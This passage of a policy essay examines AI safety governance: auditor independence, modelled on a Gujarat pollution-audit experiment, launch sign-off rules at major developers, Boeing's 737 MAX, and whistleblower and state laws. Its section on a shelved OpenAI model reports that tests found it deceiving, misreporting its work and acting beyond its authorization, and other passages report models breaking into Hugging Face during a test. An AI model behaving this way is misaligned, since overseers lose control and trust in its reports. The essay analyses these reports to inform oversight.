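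The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced rechecks at some of these plants. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors had reported that 93% of the plants met the legal limit, but the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings.

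The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. A difference in the honesty of the auditors the experiment attracted is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the fact that the regulator usually saves its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping those readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers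 give good reasons to think the readings were real.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes caused the results, because every plant in the new system got all four. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. The regulator found the results convincing enough to make random assignment compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

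### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that hires its own auditor has the same power over that auditor as a Gujarati factory had over its own. It can choose someone lenient and decline to renew the contract after a bad report. At least in principle, the same remedy could work here, with developers paying into a fund and someone else picking the auditor at random from an approved list. Random selection would help less if only three or four firms could do the work and most already had contracts with the developer.

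Rechecking is harder to copy. Particulate pollution is measured in milligrams per cubic metre, and a second laboratory that samples the same chimney ten days later should get a similar number, but there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. If one team gets useful weapons advice out of a model and another doesn't, the second team may be dishonest or just worse at writing prompts. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's could do harm, because it would pay auditors for agreeing with each other even when both had missed the same danger.

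Some of a developer's claims are much more like pollution measurements, though, because they have a right answer. Examples are the date on which employees got access to a model, how many questions from a fixed set a filter blocked, and whether the safety team signed a form. A second auditor could recheck a random sample of these claims, and a mismatch would mean that somebody had made a mistake or lied.

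For dangerous abilities, a one-sided recheck would make more sense, because a test that fails to find a danger proves little. The first team would be penalized if only the second team found a danger, but would earn no bonus if the second team found nothing. However, there would be few rechecks to learn from. A Gujarati audit team with the maximum of 15 plants made 45 visits a year, so a 20% recheck rate would cover about nine visits. At the same rate, an AI auditor that did five large audits a year could expect one recheck, and one miss wouldn't distinguish a bad auditor from an unlucky one.

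### Who tests frontier models now

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) get some of the deepest access. Taxpayers fund both, so neither depends on developers for its budget. Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes have found problems before release that developers then dealt with. Some developers have let government testers read internal documents and a model's step-by-step reasoning. The Next Web reports that CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were never released to the public, and that developers often hand over versions with reduced safeguards.

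In May 2026, CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Mintz's *AI* (2026) describes a June executive order that set up a voluntary system of government review before release. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advises companies to plan for up to 30 days of government access. Thirty days is enough for the lowest of the four assurance levels but too short for the next one up.

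A government examiner has its own problems with independence. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the review system is "voluntary" in name only and lets the president control releases under rules the public can't read. CAISI's leadership is also not well protected from the White House, which pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher chosen to run the centre, after four days.

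Private evaluators mostly have much less access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most had the same access as ordinary users and only a few got early or privileged access. Confidential contracts set the terms, which differed from job to job, and developers could strongly influence the timing and scope of an evaluation and what the evaluator published. Some system cards did not name the outside testers. Most assessments covered a system at a single point in time, and developers often updated their systems without inviting the testers back.

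METR, a non-profit research group, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that a model might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their levels. METR has traditionally relied on donations and declined payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has depended on developers for free access to models. Other evaluators take money from the companies they test. Relying on donations removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a developer that dislikes a report can still refuse access next time.

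### Anthropic's rules for external review

In its current policy, Anthropic says more than most developers about how outsiders may check it. An outside review of a Risk Report, the company's regular public account of its models' dangers, becomes compulsory when two conditions hold together:

1. The report covers a "highly capable" model, which means one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
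2. The public version is "significantly redacted", which means that Anthropic has cut so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right.

Combining the conditions has some logic. If Anthropic publishes nearly everything, anyone can review the report, so a special reviewer adds less. But the first condition leaves out a lot. Even if a model crossed both of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and the company blacked out half the report, a review would not be compulsory. Nor would a large increase in hacking ability, like the one that led Anthropic to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, make a review compulsory.

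Anthropic also decides whether each condition holds. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can judge a report to be significantly redacted. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, though that review may stay private. This power could be more useful than the compulsory rule if the Trust uses it.

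Anthropic picks the reviewers, after consulting its board and with the Trust's approval. Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither the individual reviewers nor their superiors may have close personal ties to anyone there. They should also have reasons to be candid. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose income, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. That standard is too easy to meet, because a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers would pass and would still risk losing much of that income if it displeased them.

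The rules on secrecy are better. Anthropic may cut trade secrets, private information and details that could help an attacker from the public version. It may withhold material from the reviewers only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive. Reviewers must keep confidential information to themselves but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. They also comment on whether the public version's cuts were reasonable. These terms are generous compared with the confidential contracts that Brundage and colleagues describe.

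But the reviewers may report too late to affect a launch. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge approve the report and any plans that depend on it, then send the report to the board and the Trust. The reviewers get it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their verdict could come about five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the whole review ahead of the board's. It should, because reviewers who find a serious mistake after the launch can criticize the company publicly but can no longer delay the launch.

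Anthropic also promises the reviewers only a document. It expects to spend some time answering their questions, but it does not promise to let them use the model, run tests, look through logs or interview staff. It may also split the report among several reviewers, in which case perhaps no single outsider would read all of it. This is the second level in the table above, a report with evidence attached, under unusually good conditions. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, which would catch a missing report but not errors in a report's content.

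### The auditors in the White House accord

Duball describes independent audits as a main feature of the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord had no deadlines at first, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

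Each company has until 31 January 2027, a month after it hires the auditor, to put minimum internal standards in place for its technical safety controls, so the auditor may start work before there is anything definite to audit against. Because the standards will be the company's own, an auditor could confirm that a developer met a very low standard, and the developer could then advertise a clean audit.

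Still, unlike Anthropic's policy, the accord requires all six companies to hire an auditor, however capable their models are and however much they publish. Anthropic's rules are more careful about conflicts of interest, secrecy and the right to publish, but they may rarely apply. As a signatory, Anthropic could easily give its new auditor the rights it already promises to reviewers. If the other five companies gave their auditors the same rights, the audits would be much more believable.

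### An industry body or licensed auditors

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

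A shared body could test every developer's models in the same way, pay enough to attract good staff, and notice a problem at one company that others are about to have. It would also weaken any single developer's influence over its examiner, as the central fund did in Gujarat.

One objection is that the industry would control its own examiner. Suppose three companies each pay $20 million a year towards the body. If it fails one company's model and that company leaves, the body loses a third of its income. Drawing examiners by lot wouldn't help, since the same companies would pay all of them. The Gujarat experiment offers limited reassurance because the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so it didn't test a fund that the polluters controlled.

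FINRA partly escapes this problem because most brokers who deal with the public are legally required to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI body without compulsory membership or a public supervisor would bear little resemblance to FINRA. It would need at least fees that members can't withhold after a bad result, a board on which developers are a minority, and the right to publish its findings.

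Elon Musk has suggested that companies test each other's models instead, including those of leading Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried this with each other. Rivals have the skill to test models and no wish to flatter, whereas a hired auditor may lack the skill or want to please the client. But a rival could exaggerate a danger to delay a competing product, or learn trade secrets during the tests. Two companies that test each other every few months might also learn to be lenient. American nuclear operators have long inspected each other's plants, but they rarely compete for the same customers.

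Brundage and colleagues prefer a profession of private auditors under public supervision. Auditors would have to be accredited, disclose their financial ties, and wait a set period before moving between auditing and the companies they audit. An "auditor of auditors" would supervise them, following the model of the body the United States set up in 2002 to oversee the accountants of public companies. That body decides who may audit, investigates bad audits and imposes fines.

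The accounting model deals better with incompetent and dishonest auditors than with those who favour their clients, because the client still pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 reform left this out. AI auditing also lacks accounting's centuries of agreed practice and has only a few years of experiments to draw on. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors hired under the White House accord. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from an accreditation rule, but the question is the right one to ask before 31 December.

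Another proposal is to put evaluators inside the companies. Dario Amodei wants outside teams to have "employee-like access", and OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require embedded evaluators. People who attend meetings and read logs could discover that a team had skipped a test, which nobody could learn from the finished model, and they would depend less on whistleblowers. But they might start to think like colleagues. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who doubt that auditors can stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Moving evaluators to a different company every year or two would help, though they would lose some of the knowledge that made them useful with each move.

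None of these examiners could stop a launch without further powers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants agreed ways of measuring risk, a duty to fix the faults that testers find, and a channel for telling the people affected. The factories in Gujarat support her view. They had reason to care about an honest report because it went to a regulator that could cut off their electricity. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or power to about one plant in ten.

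## Who inside a company can stop a launch

An outside tester who finds a danger can usually only report it, so someone inside the company has to act. Whether an internal control works depends on who may block a launch, who may overrule that decision, and what happens afterwards to the pay and position of the person who made it.

Suppose a developer's head of safety thinks a new model needs another month of work, but the chief executive wants to release it on Monday. If the head of safety can only give advice, the chief executive can read the objection and launch anyway. If the head of safety has a veto, the company can't release the model until they approve it. The board usually oversees the chief executive, and can question the decision and perhaps reverse it. But if the board only hears about a launch afterwards, it may be too late, because nobody can take back instructions that the model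 has already given to a criminal.

A veto is also weaker if its holder would lose money by using it. If the head of safety owns $6 million of company shares and a delay would cut the share price by 5%, blocking the launch would cost them $300,000. A chief executive who can replace the head of safety can also get around the veto by appointing someone more willing to approve the launch.

### Sign-off rules at three developers

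Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy) judge whether a Risk Report is adequate and approve any launch or development plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report and the internal feedback on it afterwards. They have to approve it only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

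This exception does not cover cases where the two executives conclude that the risk is low. They could be seriously wrong, and the board would learn of their conclusion only after the executives had approved the plans.

If both executives have to agree, the officer has a veto. But the policy doesn't specify what happens when they disagree, or who can appoint and dismiss the officer. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He is harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee because he is a co-founder, but as chief science officer he also has to judge models that his own researchers built. The officer also interprets the policy, though changes to its text need the board's approval.

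OpenAI's 2025 framework gives its safety staff a clearer role and less power. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each covered model and can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate. "Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can decide without the group. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, so they depend on the person they advise for reappointment. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster" and should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

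OpenAI's board has more authority on paper. Its Safety and Security Committee can review launch decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the four directors leading it, so he helped oversee his own decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general required a power to halt releases as a condition of OpenAI's restructuring.

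Google DeepMind has published less about who can stop a launch. Its framework allows the general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level only after the appropriate governance body accepts the safety case. It doesn't say who sits on that body or whether executives can overrule it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Internal experts and, usually, trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Not stated |
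| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An internal governance body |
| Who else must approve | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Nobody | Not stated |
| Who can reverse the decision | No stated procedure, though the board has its ordinary powers over executives | The board | Not stated |
| Who appoints the safety officer or advisers | Not stated | Leadership | Not stated |

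Anthropic's rule is better before a launch because two people have to sign, while OpenAI's is better afterwards because it explicitly gives the board power to reverse the decision. Neither company promises to tell the public when executives launch against safety staff's advice. In Braithwaite's scheme for enforced self-regulation, if management overruled a compliance director, the director had to report it to the government. An AI developer could voluntarily do something similar by publishing each year how often its leadership had rejected a safety recommendation. OpenAI would have the records, since it already lets employees ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation.

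### What Anthropic's stock market listing changes

Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day. The sign-off rules above date from July and give shareholders no role in a launch.

The listing mainly changes the pressure on the people who sign. At that valuation, a delay that lowered the share price by 1% would cost shareholders $17.5 billion, and everyone at the company could see the loss. Before the listing, the cost of a delay was more a matter of opinion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. This gives its board some protection if it accepts the loss, but the directors must still be willing to do so.

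The Trust's position is less certain. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision survived the listing and the new shares carry votes, the Trust's independence now depends partly on investors who bought shares last month. They may have no interest in safety, though scattered public shareholders would also find it hard to form a supermajority.

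A listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors about its safety practices, so its lawyers have a reason to check whether it follows its safety policy. But they may also be tempted to make the policy vaguer.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The 737 MAX gives reason to doubt internal sign-off, because two of the aircraft crashed even though some Boeing employees had a legal duty to put the regulator's interests first. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave it false readings.

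This was delegation under law rather than pure self-regulation. Congress allowed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let company employees do certification work on its behalf, but the FAA kept the final say. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturer, who reported directly to the agency. For the 737 MAX, Boeing selected the "authorized representatives" who acted for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers, so their pay and promotion depended on the company.

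The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which published its findings in September 2020, had received a 2016 Boeing survey from a whistleblower. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also stood to lose money if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft in that case.

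The committee also found that important information did not reach the FAA when it should have. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the authorized representatives knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In 2017 Boeing learned that an alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. A representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020, and Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the problem until after the first crash.

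A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA had followed its procedures. Air safety had also improved for decades under delegation, and the FAA had far too few engineers to do all the work itself. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, so moving a decision to the regulator would not always have changed it.

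Still, the withheld test result is hard to dismiss. The FAA could veto the whole aircraft, but that power was little use against a problem the agency didn't know about.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve new representatives individually and give them agency advisers they can contact directly. Company staff who interfere with a representative's work can face fines, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about critical features before it delegates decisions about those features.

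The reform dealt better with appointments and information than with pay. An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its representatives in a way that gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against them. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

An AI company's safety officer has less protection than that. No regulator approves the appointment, and the officer has no official adviser to call when the chief executive pressures them. Whistleblower laws protect some employees who report a danger, which is different from protecting someone who refuses to sign. An AI developer could copy part of the reform without waiting for a law by having independent directors appoint the officer, set the officer's pay and approve any dismissal.

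### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

The best recent example of safety staff affecting a launch is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company confirmed on 28 September 2026. OpenAI had expected to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

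The tests found more deception in GPT-6.1 Astra than in the previous model, including cases where it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users what work it had done. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* adds that OpenAI decided to shelve the model just before its developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome.

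This is good evidence that an objection from OpenAI's test team can reach the people who decide on a launch. It is weaker evidence about who has the power to stop one, because OpenAI has not said what the advisory group recommended or whether any executive wanted to go ahead. If Altman agreed with the testers from the start, no one had to overrule him.

Safety and commercial interest also partly coincided. A coding agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work will annoy customers, so a company that cared only about sales might have held it back too. A model that was honest and obedient but very good at helping burglars with alarm systems would be a harder test, since most customers would never notice the problem. OpenAI could also keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In *AI #195*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) dates the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to November,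 so the gap was only a month or two.

Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe for both internal and external use but has "an extremely high bar" when it ships a model to users. Employees may therefore have kept using the model after its release was cancelled. If the main worry is that a deceptive model could sabotage the company's own research, internal use should have a high bar too.

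### A disputed reorganisation and two resignations

Two months before the cancellation, OpenAI had reorganised the staff who assess catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

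Much of this dispute is about the word "disbanded". In both accounts, senior people are responsible for separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. It matters more whether one person below Jain still assesses those risks together. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness to run the evaluations, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards or restrictions. OpenAI's legal-compliance framework, from May 2026, still lists the head of preparedness among those who can propose changes to the document. OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times story mentions only the three research leaders and Jain.

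Specialists in separate teams may know their subjects better, but they can miss a danger that spans several subjects, such as a model that hacks a laboratory's computers to get its biological data. The change also concentrates a lot of responsibility in Jain. Her public role in the GPT-6.1 Astra decision suggests that the safety side still had influence in late September, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view of the reorganisation. The responsible innovation teams at Meta and Google had no comparable success after their own reorganisations.

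Reports that OpenAI staff gave warnings before the Hugging Face incident may be more worrying. If the reports are accurate, it matters how specific the warnings were and whether anyone who heard them could have stopped the test. Staff at a large developer probably warn about many things that never happen, and a vague warning seems much more accurate in hindsight. The incident also exposed a gap in the sign-off rules. The advisory group mainly reviews deployments, and this was an internal test, so even a strong veto over launches might not have applied.

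Two resignations followed in the autumn. One was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) also reports the response of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. He thus accepts much of Coxon's argument about the future but disputes how urgent it is now.

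David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI had just cancelled a launch, which gives the second claim some support.

Resigning from a leading AI company usually means giving up a lot of money, which makes these warnings more credible. Robinson's is more relevant to launch controls because the job involved seeing both the evidence and how the company described it. But neither complaint, as reported, identifies a launch that executives approved over a safety objection, which would be far more informative than a general judgment of the culture. Resignations also do harm, because the company loses the people most willing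 to say no.

### Protection for staff who speak out

Employees who stay need a way to object without ending their careers. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The company promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. It must tell the board promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

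Under Anthropic's policy, a complaint about the officer must reach at least one board member. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, who makes the launch decision jointly with the officer and presumably oversees most other executives. Anthropic could fix this by adding a sentence that names an independent director as a recipient of any complaint about the officer or the chief executive.

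The process also covers only breaches of the policy. Version 3.4 has no threshold for cyberattacks, so an employee who thought a new model was dangerously good at hacking might have no breach to report, even if they were right. OpenAI's rule is a little wider because employees can report violations and also raise concerns about how the company implements its framework. Its Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, includes an anonymous hotline.

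If only six people saw a test result and one of them reports it anonymously, a manager can probably guess who it was. Anthropic promises to show the full text of each Risk Report to at least 200 employees, which makes guessing harder and gives more people the chance to spot a misleading claim. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed the rule because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing. That is a fair reason, but the change leaves fewer people who have seen everything and could object.

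Non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise a company, can silence staff after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened in its exit documents to take away shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign such a clause. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the clauses. Anthropic now promises that no such clause will stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly or from disclosing that the clause exists.

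But ordinary confidentiality agreements can have much the same effect. A former employee may be free to call a launch reckless but not to publish the test results that would prove it. Readers must then choose between an alarming but vague accusation and the company's equally vague denial, as they did with Robinson and OpenAI. Anthropic could let staff take confidential evidence to its outside reviewers, who already have to keep the company's secrets.

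Anthropic's listing may make it a little safer for employees to speak out. Staff at a private company often need its cooperation to sell their shares, so managers can quietly punish a critic by withholding it. Once any restrictions on selling after the listing expire, Anthropic's employees can sell the shares they have earned on the open market, even if the chief executive disapproves of them.

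## What law adds to a voluntary promise

A whistleblower, an auditor or an unhappy director can embarrass a developer that breaks its promise, but it takes a regulator or a court to fine it. Companies also change their behavior when they expect a law, and people disagree about whether this helps the public. Some argue that the threat of law makes firms regulate themselves, so a government can get much of what it wants without legislating. Others argue that firms regulate themselves to prevent stronger laws, and that the public gets less than it could have had.

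### How firms head off a law

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett showed in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) that both views can be right about the same firm. Their model, which concerns pollution, runs like this:

1. Firms choose how far to cut pollution voluntarily.
2. Citizens see the cuts and decide whether to campaign for a law, which costs them time and money.
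3. If they campaign, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Otherwise the voluntary cuts stand.

The firms look ahead and cut just enough to make a campaign not worth the trouble.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would give the public AI safeguards worth 100 points and that campaigning for it would cost 30, leaving a net gain of 70. If developers voluntarily adopt safeguards worth 71, campaigning is no longer worthwhile, so the law isn't passed. These safeguards are weaker than the law's, but the public is one point better off because it avoids the cost of the campaign, and the developers are better off too. If a campaign cost only 10, developers would have to offer more than 90. If it cost 95, they would need to offer only 6.

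So the threat of law leads firms to restrain themselves, which keeps the law from being passed. Maxwell and his colleagues worked out conditions under which everyone gains, once the costs of lobbying are counted. They also used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat, and found that firms cut toxic releases more where membership was higher. That fits the model, although places with many conservationists may differ in other ways.

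The public's gain depends on developers delivering what they promised. If they promise 71 and deliver 40, the public gets 40 instead of the 70 it would otherwise have had, and by the time anyone notices, the legislature may have moved on. This danger is greater in AI than in pollution because an AI company can delete a paragraph from its policy overnight, while a factory that has bought a filter has little reason to remove it. The public can also lose if the people who would campaign are not the people who would be hurt, or if firms make campaigning more expensive.

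California's experience gives the sceptics some support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 as well. But Anthropic supported the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, while several industry groups opposed it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI also opposed the bill, then asked the state to strengthen the law after OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face.

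Developers may have written their safety frameworks to avoid a law, but none of this proves it. If they did, they only partly succeeded. California passed a law anyway, but based it on the frameworks that the companies already had.

### When American factories followed through

The best evidence on how law affects such promises comes from air pollution regulation. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to regulating themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduces penalties for facilities that find, report and correct their own violations.

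Making the commitment was the symbolic part. Short and Toffel wanted to know whether anything happened next, so they looked at whether a facility's compliance practices and outcomes improved afterwards. They found three things:

- Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them, and their competitors, closely.
- They were also more likely to follow through when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.
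- Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

Inspection pressure helped and explicit threats did not, even though an inspector is also a kind of threat. Short and Toffel explain the difference by managers' motives. A manager who volunteers may come to think of the programme as the right thing to do, and regular inspections help maintain that commitment. A manager who signs to get rid of a threat has less reason to follow through, because signing has already removed it.

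Another possible explanation is that facilities that volunteer without being threatened were more serious to begin with. If so, dropping the threats would not improve the reluctant ones. Either way, a regulator should have less trust in a promise obtained through threats.

The finding about competitors may be the most useful one for AI, because inspecting both players in the release game would give each a reason to expect the other to wait. But these facilities volunteered while already subject to a binding law enforced by inspectors. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement", and most AI developers made their promises before any such enforcement existed.

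### From framework to legal duty

Three recent schemes require developers to have a safety framework and follow it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states that have enacted such a law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models, with the main duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue test | Developers that sign it; the safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations |
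| What they publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | A framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries where needed; the full documents go to the European Commission's AI Office |
| Must they follow their own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of what they sign |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
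| Staff protection | For employees who handle the risk of critical incidents | None of its own; general state law applies | A promise not to retaliate, alongside EU whistleblower law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the EU's AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, later amended, due to take effect in January 2027 | Published in July 2025; the Commission has had power to fine since August 2026 |

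A developer that refuses to sign the voluntary code, as Meta did, is still bound by the AI Act. It must assess and reduce systemic risks and satisfy the Commission in some other way. The code is therefore a convenient way to comply with the law, which is a much stronger reason to sign than the publicity of appearing with a president.

California's act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights, the use of outside evaluators, and risks from models used inside the company. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, so it could perhaps satisfy the item on outside evaluators by explaining that it seldom uses them.

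Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This is one of the act's better features, because the public report is due only when a company releases a model to others. But the act gives the office no inspectors to check whether the summaries are right.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the general approach. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions, makes them disclose evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it. The evidence can then inform better laws. This approach is sensible as long as public bodies do check the evidence. Ziosi also wants California to build up its capacity for evaluating models and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

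The act strongly protects the staff it covers. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. A programmer on the product team who came across an alarming test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but may not cover a danger that breaks no rule.

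A penalty of $1 million is tiny for these companies. At its second-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in that much revenue about every 20 minutes. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a court might multiply the penalty if a breach continued for weeks or involved several models. Under Europe's maximum, a company with $20 billion in turnover could owe $600 million. In the release game, only the European fine looks large enough to change a decision about a flagship model, and only if the Commission is reasonably likely to find the breach.

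### An alleged breach and an incident outside the rules

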